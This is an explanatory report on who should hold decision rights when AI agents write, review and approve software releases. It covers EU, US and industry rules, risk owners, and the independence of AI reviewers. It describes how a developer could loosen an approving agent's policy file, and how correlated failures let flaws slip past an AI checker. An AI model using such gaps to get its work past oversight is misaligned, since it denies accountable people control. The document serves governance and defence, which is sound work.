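# Who decides when AI agents write and release software: assigning decisions between agents and accountable people

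## Release pipelines, AI agents and the six decisions to be assigned

A release pipeline is the sequence of steps that takes a change from written code to software that users run. Machines have long handled the repetitive steps, such as running tests and copying files to servers, while people wrote the code, reviewed each other's work and decided what to release. AI agents now do some of the work that people did. An AI agent is a language model that plans and carries out several steps with tools, such as editing code, running tests or starting a deployment. Some large technology companies report that agents now write most of their new code, and since September 2026 commercial products have let agents approve changes as well.

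An organisation that works this way still has to assign six decisions: setting the purpose of a change, accepting its risk, stopping it, handling exceptions, giving final approval, and explaining the result.

### One change, from request to users

At a hypothetical online shop, developers and agents open 300 pull requests a week. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, submitted for checks and approval. Agents write most of these requests. Twelve people review all 300, an average of 25 each per week, or five per working day.

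Three of the shop's changes will come up again. The first gives a page a new colour, the second adds an order status called "expired", and the third alters the login code. The login change touches only a few lines, but a mistake in it could lock customers out or let a stranger in.

The order status is the best example for explaining the pipeline because only the coding is easy. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (Wang and Liu, 2026) uses it as a running example, and the shop's version follows that one. The shop's system records each order as either active or cancelled. "Cancelled" covers both orders that customers cancelled because they changed their minds and orders that the system closed because payment didn't arrive in time. The support team wants to tell these apart, so it files a request in the issue tracker, a shared list where developers describe and discuss tasks.

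Someone then has to write the specification, which states what the software should and must not do and includes the criteria for accepting a change. Wang and Liu raise the questions it would have to settle. What happens if a payment comes through just after the order has expired? What happens if a refund is already under way? Can anyone tell from old records which cancelled orders had actually expired? How should older software that connects to the shop handle a status it doesn't recognise? On what day do the sales statistics switch to the new meaning? An agent can add the status throughout the code without answers to any of these questions. Two agents, one working on the order system and the other on the customer app, can also use different meanings of the status and produce code that is correct within each system but wrong when the two are combined.

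The developer or agent writes the code on a branch, a separate line of work that doesn't affect the shared code, and records each set of related edits as a commit, which others can later reverse. Small programs called tests then run the new code and check whether it does what it should. Next, the author opens a pull request. Reviewers read it, ask for alterations and approve it once they are satisfied. The approved change can then be merged, which means adding it to the shared code.

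Deployment puts the merged code onto the machines that serve users. The shop begins with a canary release, a deployment to a small share of users (2 percent in this invented case), so that faults can be found before they affect everyone. If failed payments climb, the shop can order a rollback, which returns the running software to its previous version. A rollback would not fully undo this change, because orders that the new version has already marked "expired" would keep that mark, which the old version does not recognize. If the canary release goes well, the shop deploys to all users.

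### Where agents now act

Agents entered this sequence at the coding stage and have since moved towards the later ones. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) distinguish agents that a developer supervises from agents that work alone. With a supervised agent, the developer watches the edits, approves them and is responsible for integrating them into the shared code. An autonomous agent takes a task and returns a pull request. GitHub, the platform where much of the world's software is developed, launched such an agent in May 2025. A developer could assign it an issue as they would to a colleague. The agent then found the relevant code on its own machine, made the edits, ran the tests and put its commits into a draft pull request, which a person still reviewed and merged.

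Review came next. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge. *When AI builds itself* reports the company's own retrospective test, which found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's public site and missed the rest.

Approving changes is the newest step that AI agents have taken on. Smith (2026) reports in *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests* that GitHub's Copilot, which could previously only review pull requests, gained the power to approve them in September 2026. At PyTorch, a widely used open-source machine learning library, an AI reviewer can now approve changes from the project's own maintainers, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight*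 (2026).

Anthropic's Claude Ship, launched in November 2026, divides the work among several agents. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) describes one that reviews changes, one that repairs failing checks and merge conflicts but cannot approve anything, and one that approves changes. The approving agent follows a policy that the team writes in plain language and stores in a file beside the code. It can approve routine changes, and the rest go to a person. If the team also switches on GitHub's automatic merging, a pull request can be merged into the shared code without a person handling it. According to ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*, Anthropic warns that the product may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities, and advises most customers to run it first in an observe-only mode.

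Software teams seem to trust AI less as a change gets closer to users. In TechRadar's *How far can AI coding agents go independently?*, Gearset's head of product reports on the company's survey of teams that work with Salesforce, in which trust in AI was 82 percent for building and 58 percent for release. The survey covers only one part of the industry, and Gearset has a commercial interest there because it sells release tools.

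### Merging, deploying and exposing

Approving a pull request is a decision to merge a change, not to release it. Two more decisions follow before the change reaches customers.

A merge affects the other developers first. They build on the shared code, so a fault in it spreads into their work, though no customer has seen the change yet. Deployment affects the running machines and the data they hold, but customers may still notice nothing, because developers can ship a feature behind a feature flag, a setting that turns the feature on for some users and off for others. The shop could merge the "expired" status on Monday, deploy it on Tuesday with the flag off, and start showing it to customers a week later.

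Each decision also requires different knowledge. A reviewer can judge from the code and tests whether a change is fit to merge. The decision to deploy it today depends on the state of the servers and who is available to watch them. The decision to show customers "expired" on their order page this week depends on whether support staff can explain it, and perhaps on whether a big sale starts tomorrow, neither of which a reviewer can learn from the pull request.

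Many teams automate the steps so that merging code deploys it and makes the feature live immediately. One approval then covers the merge, the deployment and the release, whatever the approver intended. This matters more when the approver is an agent that has a policy about code but can't see the sales calendar.

### Doing the work, having the authority, being accountable

A decision right is the recognised authority to make a given decision and have it take effect. Someone whom colleagues regard as the person to ask lacks an effective right if their decisions have no effect in the pipeline, and someone who can carry out a decision lacks a recognised right if nobody has agreed that the choice is theirs. Wang and Liu give the example of a repository administrator who can merge code but has no formal authority to accept the resulting business or safety risk. A compliance officer may have that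 authority but no access to the servers.

An agent does the work of writing the login change and running the tests. A senior developer may have the authority to approve it. If an intruder gets into customers' accounts a month later, the head of security is accountable, which means having to explain the decision and bear the consequences. One person can fill all these roles in a small company. In a large one, the roles become divided among different people, and agents speed up that division because the amount of work done is no longer a good guide to how many people were there to think about it.

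An agent can do the work and exercise authority that a person has delegated to it. In a delegated approval, the agent approves a change without human review, under a written rule that specifies which changes it may approve, within what limits and until when. The rule does not transfer accountability to the agent, which can produce an explanation but has no job, licence or money to lose. In Wang and Liu's model, an identifiable person or institution still accepts the risk. They assume this, in line with current governance frameworks, and do not claim to have demonstrated it.

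The usual documents can obscure these distinctions. A RACI chart lists who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each task, but it may not show whether one person on it can overrule another. GitHub's CODEOWNERS file lists the people who look after each part of the code, but an organisation can fill it in carefully while one executive still makes every final decision.

### The six decisions

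In the table, residual risk is the chance and size of harm that remain after all checks. An exception is a case that the normal rules do not cover, or in which someone asks to set a rule aside.

| Decision | Question it answers | When it arises | What goes wrong if nobody holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the purpose | What should the software do, and what must it never do? | Before coding starts, and again whenever the specification turns out to have a gap | The agent fills the gap with a guess. Customers pay for expired orders and get neither goods nor refund. |
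| Accepting the risk | Is the residual risk tolerable? | Before release, for a single change or for a whole class of changes | People take passing tests for consent. After a break-in, it emerges that no one ever agreed to run that risk. |
| Stopping | Should this agent, this release or all delegated approval halt now? | At any time, most often during a canary release or soon after full deployment | Staff watch failed payments climb while they look for somebody willing to order the rollback. |
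| Handling exceptions | What happens when the rules do not fit, or someone wants to set one aside? | In emergencies and with unfamiliar kinds of change | An urgent repair waits for hours, or staff go round the rules and make a habit of it. |
| Giving final approval | Does this change go ahead, in this form, now? | After review and before the merge; also before deployment and exposure, where the organisation keeps them apart | Finished changes pile up, or they go out because the last automatic check turned green. |
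| Explaining the result | What did the organisation release, why, and on whose authority? | When a customer, manager or auditor asks, and after any fault | The logs identify the agent that acted, but nobody can give the reason, and customers hear conflicting stories. |

People most often confuse accepting the risk with giving final approval. The shop's head of product might accept the risk of all colour changes to ordinary pages once, in writing. Someone must still approve or reject each colour change, either a reviewer or an agent under a delegation rule. For the login change, the same person may well make both decisions in one sitting, but they are still separate decisions. A well-made change can carry a risk that the company does not want. Even when the risk is tolerable, it can be wrong to release the change on a Friday evening.

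### How much code AI writes, and how much of it ships

AI generated 25 percent of Google's new code in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). In *Cloud Next '26*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), put the share at 75 percent in April 2026, up from 50 percent the previous autumn, and described this code as "AI-generated and approved by engineers". He did not explain how Google calculates the share. Meta was aiming for a similar level by mid-2026.

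Anthropic's numbers are higher. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. Anthropic counts lines merged to production that it can trace to Claude, and it considers the result conservative because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. In the filing for its stock-market listing, the company put Claude's share at more than 90 percent of contributions in September 2026, as reported in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The two figures don't establish a rise from 80 to 90 percent, because they may measure different things. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing doesn't define a "contribution", which could be a line or a whole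 set of changes.

The figures for volume need the same care. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. The filing puts the following quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 average, a jump so large that the two measures may well differ. No outsider has checked any of these numbers, and both companies sell the tools involved. It is still hard to doubt that volume is rising, and Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck.

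Demirer and colleagues, a group of economists, provide independent evidence on later stages of the pipeline from a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared the subsequent output of each developer who adopted an AI tool with that of a similarly active developer from the same calendar week a year earlier. Commits rose by 40 percent with tools that complete code as the developer types, by 140 percent when developers also used supervised agents, and by 180 percent when they used autonomous agents as well. The number of projects a developer worked on rose by only 50 percent, and releases by 30 percent.

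Comparing the 180 percent rise in commits with the 30 percent rise in releases is a little unfair. The economists calculated no effect on releases for autonomous agents because, as Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity*, these agents cannot release software directly. It is fairer to compare the 30 percent with the 140 percent rise in commits without autonomous agents, though the gap is still wide. Supervised agents alone raised lines of code by 741 percent, pull requests by 65 percent and releases by 20 percent.

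Demirer and colleagues explain this with a weak-link model, in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between these two inputs at 0.25. At zero, neither input could replace the other. At any value below one, extra code adds less and less unless human effort also grows. Suppose, for illustration, that a stage's output initially rises by 0.5 percent for each additional 1 percent of incoming code. Under their formula, even unlimited code would multiply that stage's output by at most (1 − 0.5)^(−1/3), or about 1.26, if human effort stayed the same.

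The data are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Some of the additional commits may have been worth less, and the economists could judge quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads in app stores, where they found more new apps but no increase in total use. They also could not see software that companies build for internal use. In their model, unless the work is fully automated, a person has to review what an agent produces before it is useful. The approval products of autumn 2026 let an organisation drop that review for some changes, and an organisation with 300 pull requests a week and 12 reviewers has an obvious reason to try them.

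## What law, audit standards and contracts already require

The shop is only partly free to decide whether some changes can skip human review. Laws, audit standards and contracts already settle parts of the six decisions. Which requirements apply depends on the organisation's business and on what the code affects. A shop that takes card payments has to follow the card industry's security standard. A bank in the EU has legal duties for every change to its systems, and a company listed in the United States has to show that it controls the software behind its accounts.

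Rules differ on who must approve a software change. A few require a human, others require a second party independent of the author, and the rest accept any documented procedure that the organisation actually follows. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* defends the web hosting company's practice by arguing that audit standards require a controlled process, not a human reviewer. This argument for letting agents approve changes holds for only some of the rules.

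### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the provider, which is the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, guard against trusting it too readily, override its output and stop it.

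Article 26(2), as worded on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to "natural persons who have the necessary competence, training and authority". In law, a natural person is a human being, so an agent cannot fill this role. An employee who may watch the system but has no power to intervene cannot fill it either, because they lack the necessary authority.

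Even so, Article 26(2) does not require a person to approve each output. The Act requires this only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Blue Note Logic's *Deployers's obligations* summarises Article 14 as requiring at least two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act allows some exceptions for police and border authorities.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were late. They are now due on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of Annex III uses.

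Writing and approving software is not on that list. Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, find nothing in the Act's classification that makes coding agents high-risk. These duties could still apply to the shop if it used AI for something else. Using an AI system to score its developers' performance would be a high-risk use in employment. If its agents wrote an AI credit check for customers who pay in instalments, the credit check would be high-risk, but the agents would not.

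### Financial firms under DORA

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, payment institutions and other financial firms since January 2025. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) contains DORA's detailed rules on software changes. Article 17 covers all changes to software, hardware and security settings, however small. For each change, the firm must have mechanisms to keep the functions that approve changes independent of those that request and implement them.

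A development team that approved its own work would break the rule even if it always followed a careful written procedure. But the regulation refers to "functions", not people, and doesn't require a human to read each change. The firm must review source code using both static testing, which examines code without running it, and dynamic testing, which runs it, and machines routinely do both.

The regulation also reaches the other decisions:

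- The business function concerned and the owner of the system must approve requirements, especially those on security. A development team therefore cannot set the purpose alone.
- The firm must assign responsibility for aborting a change and for recovering from a failed one.
- An emergency change can go ahead under adequate safeguards, but the firm must document, reassess and approve it afterwards.
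- The firm must be able to identify who performed each action in its systems. An agent that works through a developer's account would make that difficult.

The decision to accept risk stays with the firm's management body. DORA gives that body ultimate responsibility for risk from information technology, and the firm cannot pass this responsibility on to a supplier or a tool.

Some smaller firms follow a simplified regime. Article 38 (reproduced in Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation*) still requires them to record, test and approve all changes, but it does not repeat the clause on independent functions.

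### Card payments under PCI DSS

An ordinary shop is more likely to deal with the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024). Card companies and banks impose it by contract on businesses that store, process or transmit card data; it is not a law. Version 4.0.1 has been the only active version since the end of 2024, according to the council's *Just Published PCI DSS v4.0.1*. The council took comments on it between 3 June and 20 July 2026, according to Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security*, so the wording may change.

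Under requirement 6.2.3, the shop must have custom software reviewed for vulnerabilities before release. An applicability note allows manual review, automated review or both. For manual reviews, requirement 6.2.3.1 requires a reviewer who knows secure coding and did not write the code. Management must then review and approve the change. "Management" means a person who is formally accountable for release control and is neither the author nor the reviewer. Releasing human-written code with only manual review therefore takes three people.

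Oddly, a business needs fewer people if a machine does the review. Vercel is right on this point, at least about the wording. The standard doesn't define "automated", and its drafters may well have had code scanners in mind, but the requirement doesn't exclude language models.

Approval is separate from review. Requirement 6.5.1 calls for documented approval "by authorized parties" for every change to the production systems within the standard's scope, however the business reviewed it. The guidance beside this requirement recommends approval by individuals with the authority and knowledge to understand the change's impact. Unlike the requirement, the guidance is not binding, so an agent's approval may not breach the letter of 6.5.1. A business that relied on this would have to persuade its assessor that an agent can be an authorised party.

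The PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles* are only guidance, but they deal with agents directly. They say businesses should not let AI systems give management-level approvals, because AI systems cannot take on responsibility. Under the principles, agents may create, test and deploy software, but a responsible human should remain involved in the process as a whole.

The same guidance lets a responsible person authorise an agent's actions one by one or give blanket approval if a risk analysis supports it, so a human need not approve every change. The council's example is an agent that installs security patches. The council does not say whether the same reasoning would cover new payment code, which can go wrong in many more ways than a patch from a known supplier.

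### Sarbanes-Oxley and SOC 2

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 (SOX) is a US law that applies to companies with securities listed in the United States, including foreign ones. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to personally certify the company's quarterly and annual reports and take responsibility for its internal controls. Section 404 requires management to assess every year whether the company's controls over financial reporting work. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls.

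The requirements for software changes come from how auditors test controls, as neither section mentions source code or reviewers. If a program calculates revenue, an unauthorised edit to it could falsify the accounts, so auditors check who can change the program and who approved each change. They commonly expect that someone other than the developer approved each change and that the developer could not have put it into production alone. Companies usually measure their controls against the COSO framework, under which they should separate incompatible duties, or use other controls where separation is impractical.

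Vercel's argument is therefore correct about the text of SOX but risky to rely on in an audit, because a company needs evidence that satisfies its own auditor, and auditors may disagree about an agent. Meta excludes code covered by SOX from automatic approval.

These requirements can apply to code that seems unrelated to finance. Adding the "expired" order status to help the shop's support team is a change to a financial control if the shop is listed in the United States and its accounting system uses order statuses to calculate sales or refunds owed.

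SOC 2 gives an organisation the most freedom. A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on a company's controls, measured against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. No general law requires one, but business customers often do. The criterion on changes, CC8.1, covers how the company authorises, designs, tests, approves and implements them, but does not specify who or what approves them. CC6.3, the criterion on access to systems, requires the company to consider separation of duties when it grants access.

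The argument for a controlled process holds here, but the company writes its own controls, and the auditor tests whether it followed them. If the shop's control description promises that a second developer approves every pull request, each agent approval is a deviation, even though CC8.1 would have allowed a different control. The shop would have to rewrite the control before switching the agent on. It would also have to check its contracts, because it may have promised a business customer human review that no audit standard requires.

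### Can an agent be the second party?

Separation of duties means that whoever makes a change may not approve it. The guidance in PCI DSS gives two reasons for this rule. A second party may catch errors, and fraud becomes harder because two people would have to collude.

Using one agent to write code and another to approve it does not by itself prevent one person from controlling a change from start to finish. Suppose a developer asks an agent to weaken the login check, and a second agent, under a different account, approves changes according to a policy file. If the developer can edit that file, he can loosen the policy and then have his change approved without any other person making a decision. The PCI DSS guidance on access warns against this kind of control and suggests giving configuration and the approval of changes to different people.

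The arrangement is easier to defend if the developer cannot change the policy. The head of security might own the policy, be the only person allowed to change it, and run the approving agent under credentials that developers cannot use. The developer then could not override the agent if it rejected his change. The second party would be the head of security rather than the agent, because the head of security has approved a class of changes in advance. Auditors already accept automated controls of this sort, such as a program that blocks a payment when the invoice doesn't match the order.

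Such a program gives the same answer every time, so under US auditing standards an auditor can test it once and rely on it in later years, as long as nobody has changed it and the controls around it still work. The language model behind an agent can give different answers to the same input, as the PCI Security Standards Council points out, and its behaviour can drift, so one successful test proves much less. The council recommends validating AI systems throughout their use. An approving agent built on the same model as the agent that wrote the code may also overlook the same mistakes, which makes the rule less effective at catching errors even where it still protects against fraud.

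It is also unclear who counts as the author when an agent writes the code. PCI DSS says the manual reviewer must not be the "originating code author". A developer who asked an agent for the code could claim not to be its author and review it himself. That would meet the wording of the rule but not its purpose, since the developer chose what to ask for. DORA closes this gap by requiring the approving function to be independent of both the function that requested the change and the one that implemented it. An organisation outside DORA would do well to copy that rule and treat whoever instructed the agent as an author.

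An agent's approval can satisfy separation of duties under SOC 2 if the company's own controls provide for it. There is a reasonable case that it can also do so under DORA when an independent function owns the agent and its policy. Under SOX, it depends on the auditor. Under PCI DSS, an agent can do the review but cannot give the management approval that follows a manual review. None of the binding texts discusses an AI agent as approver, so an organisation relying on one of these readings should get its auditor's or regulator's view first.

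### What tool terms and product liability add

Contracts make it difficult for an organisation to recover losses caused by an agent's mistake from the company that supplied the agent. Treude, whose study Farrag and Saber summarise, examined 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools. Providers consistently gave users the rights to the output and made them responsible for its correctness, its legality and the consequences of using it. These terms did not change with how much work the tool did on its own. They suit a tool that suggests a line for a developer to accept or reject, but they fit less well when an agent plans and carries out a large change.

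These terms allocate losses between provider and customer, but don't specify who at the customer should check the code, or how. A customer could delegate every approval to an agent without necessarily breaking the terms, but would remain answerable for the result. In a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Farrag and Saber point out that Cursor's terms make users responsible for evaluating suggestions, although its product can do that evaluation and record an approval.

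An agreement between two companies also cannot remove the rights of an injured customer. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies, through national laws, to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software as a product, whether it runs on a device or users reach it over the internet, and treats the developer as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

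Liability under the directive does not depend on fault. The injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but courts can presume some of this, for example if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as ordered. A manufacturer also remains liable for defects caused by software updates within its control. Neither having a person approve the update nor using an agent changes the manufacturer's defences, though the approval record may still matter as evidence.

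The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for professional purposes. It does not cover purely financial loss, so if a faulty login change let an intruder spend a customer's store credit, the customer would probably need another legal basis for a claim. The shop's website is also less certain to count as a product than a phone app the shop gives to customers.

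### The six decisions against the sources

The AI Act column applies only to high-risk systems. "No rule" means the source does not assign the decision for an individual software change.

| Decision | AI Act | DORA | PCI DSS | SOX | SOC 2 | Tool terms and product liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the purpose | Provider defines the system's intended use | Business function and system owner approve requirements | Written reason for each change | No rule | Documented process to authorise changes | No rule |
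| Accepting the risk | No rule | Management body has ultimate responsibility | Written security impact, but no named risk owner | Chief executive and finance chief certify controls | Company sets its own controls | Tool user bears the consequences; manufacturer is liable for covered damage |
| Stopping | A person must be able to halt the system | Assigned responsibility for aborting and recovery | Procedure for returning to a secure state | No rule | Documented process for incidents | No rule |
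| Handling exceptions | No rule | Safeguards first, assessment and approval afterwards | No emergency exemption in 6.5.1 | No rule; auditors test the company's procedure | Documented process for emergency changes | No rule |
| Giving final approval | Two people, for remote biometric identification only | Function independent of requester and implementer | Authorised party; also a manager after manual review | Usually a second person, by audit practice | Documented approval, by whatever means the company defines | User is responsible for correctness |
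| Explaining the result | Deployer keeps the system's logs | Documented change and identifiable users | Documented change and approval | Evidence for management and auditor | Evidence that the control worked | Court can order disclosure of evidence |

For the login change, assume the shop is a private company in the EU with no SOC 2 report, and its customer accounts have no connection to card data. The AI Act's high-risk duties do not cover its coding agents, DORA does not cover its business, and SOX does not apply because it has no US-listed securities. PCI DSS would apply only if the login could affect the security of the systems that handle cards. EU data protection law requires appropriate security for customers' accounts but doesn't prescribe who approves code. So no text in the table requires a person to approve the login change, the most dangerous of the shop's three changes, and the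 shop would have to adopt that rule itself if it wanted it.

A colour change, by contrast, could come under an outside rule if it adds a script to the page where customers enter their card numbers. The shop must then confirm that the script is authorised, protect it against tampering and record in writing why the page needs it, even if the card form belongs to an outside payment company. The rule allows an automated workflow to authorise the script.

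Code that handles card payments is the clearest case for human approval. Suppose that 15 of the shop's 300 weekly pull requests touch such code (also an invented figure). If people review the code, each request needs a knowledgeable reviewer and a separate manager accountable for releases, which makes 30 human checks a week. If the shop uses an automated review instead, it can drop the human reviewer but still needs documented approval from an authorised party for all 15. The safest reading of the standard and its guidance is that this party should be a person. The agent can prepare the evidence for that decision and deploy the code once it is approved.

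## Naming the person who accepts the risk

No outside rule requires the shop to submit its login change to a person, so the shop has to decide who may accept that risk. It needs a risk owner, a named person with the authority to accept or refuse the residual risk of a change, who is accountable for that choice.

### Permission to merge and authority to accept risk

Suppose any of the shop's twelve reviewers can merge an approved pull request. The repository's settings ensure that whoever merges it has the right account and that the tests have passed, but they don't establish whether that person has the authority to accept the risk of a break-in for the shop.

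If the login change lets a stranger into customers' accounts, the shop may have to refund purchases, write to everyone affected and put extra staff on the phones for a week, all paid for from budgets that a reviewer doesn't control.

When a change took a developer a week, a manager had probably heard about it before review. An agent can produce the same change in an afternoon, so the merge may be the first chance anyone has to ask whether the organization wants it.

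### Candidate, eligible, accepted

Developers often call a change "done" when they mean only that somebody has finished writing it. Wang and Liu replace the word with three states. A change is a candidate once the agent has produced something that others can evaluate. It becomes eligible when it meets six conditions:

- Someone with the authority to do so has settled its purpose, its limits and the meaning of its key terms.
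- The agent stayed within its task, permissions and budget.
- Reviewers can trace where the change came from and what it depends on.
- Sufficient evidence supports every important claim about it.
- The team is ready to deploy it, watch it and recover from a fault.
- Every area it affects has a valid risk owner.

The change is accepted, and may enter the shared code, only when every required risk owner has formally recorded their consent. The agent that wrote the change can help show that it is eligible, but cannot accept it.

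Because eligibility and acceptance are separate, a developer can't treat thorough tests as consent, and a manager can't make up for missing evidence by signing. If nobody has tested what happens when a payment arrives after an order has expired, the "expired" change remains a candidate, even if the code compiles and all the ordinary tests pass. Eligibility can also lapse. If the shop changes its refund policy while the request is waiting, the team has to check whether the evidence still applies.

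### One final risk owner or several

Wang and Liu classify organisations by who can overrule whom. In a "single-center" organisation, one person has the final say on every risk and can override everyone else without changing the rules. In a "multi-anchor" organisation, at least two risk owners each have the final say over an area, and none can normally overrule another. The classification doesn't depend on headcount. A founder who goes from one agent to twenty still makes every final decision, while two engineers form a multi-anchor organisation if each can block changes and the other can't unblock them.

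By this test, many companies that seem to have several risk owners probably have one. If the shop's chief executive can approve a change that the head of Payments has refused, the head of Payments is only an adviser. The refusal would be binding only if the shop had a rule that barred the chief executive from overriding it for an individual change. She could still abolish the rule, but she would have to do it openly.

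Laws, contracts or professional rules sometimes require independent risk owners. Where they don't, the organisation has a trade-off between the independent judgement another risk owner would bring and the extra waiting. A shortage of reviewers is not a good reason to add a risk owner, because the organisation can add reviewers, human or automated, under the existing one.

When a change needs several risk owners, all of them must accept it. Which owners are needed depends on the change. A new page colour, for example, may need only the head of product, even in a company with several independent risk owners.

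Assume that the shop has made its heads of Orders and Payments independent of each other. The "expired" status needs both of them, since it changes what an order's history means and also what the shop does with money that arrives late. The head of Orders has accepted the change and the head of Payments has not. With ∧ standing for "and", Wang and Liu's rule gives:

accepted = eligible ∧ accepted by Orders ∧ accepted by Payments = true ∧ true ∧ false = false

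The change is eligible but cannot go into the shared code, however many agents have finished their work on it. The right next step depends on what is missing:

| Situation | State of the change | What the shop should do |
|---|---|---|
| No test covers a payment that arrives after expiry | Candidate | Have the agent supply the evidence |
| The head of Payments has left and nobody has taken over | Candidate, because one area has no valid risk owner | Appoint a successor |
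| The evidence is complete, Orders has accepted, and Payments has not | Eligible, awaiting acceptance | Keep the merge blocked and get a decision from Payments |
| Orders and Payments have both accepted | Accepted | Let it proceed to the merge |

In the formula, "false" means that the person either refused to accept the risk or didn't answer. The shop should record which of these happened, because a refusal requires a different design, while someone who hasn't answered needs a reminder. The shop can set a deadline for answers, but it should never treat a missed deadline as acceptance.

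Wang and Liu require acceptance before the merge. A shop that uses feature flags might reasonably merge the code first and wait for Payments to accept the risk before showing the new status to any customer. That would be safe only if the code did nothing while the flag was off, and the shop would have to block turning on the flag as strictly as it would have blocked the merge.

Their framework comes from a preprint and has not been tested, and the order status example is hypothetical. They say the classification would be of little use if researchers compared organisations of similar size and risk and found that the distribution of authority did not predict delays, faults or recovery.

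### Finding out who holds the authority

The names on an organisation chart may not be the people who decide. Wang and Liu look at three kinds of evidence:

- Written rules include job descriptions, contracts, approval policies and explicit statements about who may accept which risks.
- Technical permissions determine who can merge, deploy, roll back or block a change.
- Actual practice is what people do in an ordinary week: who accepts changes, who refuses them, and who overrules whom.

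At the shop, the written policy might name the head of Payments as risk owner for payment code, while the repository lets any senior developer merge it. The repository's history might show that a lead developer in Orders has approved every payment change since spring because the head of Payments has been too busy.

Wang and Liu advise recording such a conflict instead of assuming that one kind of evidence wins. Until somebody resolves it, there is no valid way to accept the affected changes, and they are not properly eligible. The shop should therefore hold new payment changes, except emergencies covered by its exception procedure, and ask whoever controls the rules to decide. That person shouldn't automatically restore the written policy. If the head of Payments has no time for the role, enforcing the policy would delay changes without ending the neglect. After choosing someone, the shop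 should update the policy, change the permissions so that nobody can merge without that person's recorded acceptance, and check a few weeks later that people are following the new arrangement.

### The authorizing official as a precedent

US federal agencies already have officials who accept the risk of operating a computer system. *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (Ross, 2018) sets out how an agency decides whether it may operate a system. An authorizing official makes that decision. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes this person as a senior official or executive who formally assumes responsibility for operating a system "at an acceptable level of risk". The official typically controls the system's budget or is responsible for the work that depends on it.

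The system's owner assembles a package of evidence, including the security and privacy plans, the assessors' reports and a list of weaknesses still to fix. The official consults the agency's senior risk managers, then authorises the system or refuses. An authorisation can carry conditions and an end date. If the official accepts a known weakness, the weakness stays on record and staff continue to monitor it.

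An authorizing official may appoint a representative to coordinate the daily work, and software can compile the evidence. But the official cannot delegate the decision to accept the risk or the signing of the document that records it. In federal agencies, only government personnel can hold the post, which excludes contractors.

This precedent concerns whole systems. The official does not normally approve individual changes, but decides whether a significant change calls for a new authorisation. An agency that monitors a system continuously can also replace the authorisation's end date with regular reviews, at which the official decides whether the risk is still tolerable. The shop's risk owners could likewise set conditions under which an agent may approve a class of routine changes, and revisit the decision every few months. This extends the framework, because Ross wrote before agents could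 approve code.

The federal system is evidence that large organisations can maintain such a role. It doesn't establish that naming an official prevents failures, and it relies on assessors, system owners and security officers that a small organisation doesn't have.

### Does the risk owner have to be a person?

Wang and Liu assume that an agent cannot hold this role. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues for a similar conclusion and starts from a weakness in automated checking. Let b be the probability that an agent puts a flaw into a piece of work, and t the probability that a checking agent misses a flaw there. Both vary with the difficulty of the work. Averaged over all work, the probability that a flaw gets past both agents is:

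E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

The first term is the product of the two average rates, and it would be the whole answer if the agents' failures were unrelated. The second term is the covariance, which is positive when both agents tend to fail on the same work.

A checking agent can miss far more flaws when it fails on the same changes as the agents that wrote them. Suppose the shop's writing agents put a flaw into 30 of the 300 weekly changes, and the checking agent misses 20 percent of flaws when they are spread evenly across all changes (invented figures). If the agents' failures are unrelated, 6 flaws get through. If the writing agents and the checking agent fail only on the same difficult quarter of the changes, all 30 flaws fall among those 75 changes, where the checking agent misses 80 percent of them, and 24 get through.

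This is a reason for independent checks, though Ghanem concedes that they need not be human. He cites an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which a majority vote among three agent-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. Conventional tools such as static analysers share none of a language model's tendencies, but they find only the kinds of fault they were designed to find. In his view, people remain accountable, keep authority over the specification, and can halt the system as a last resort.

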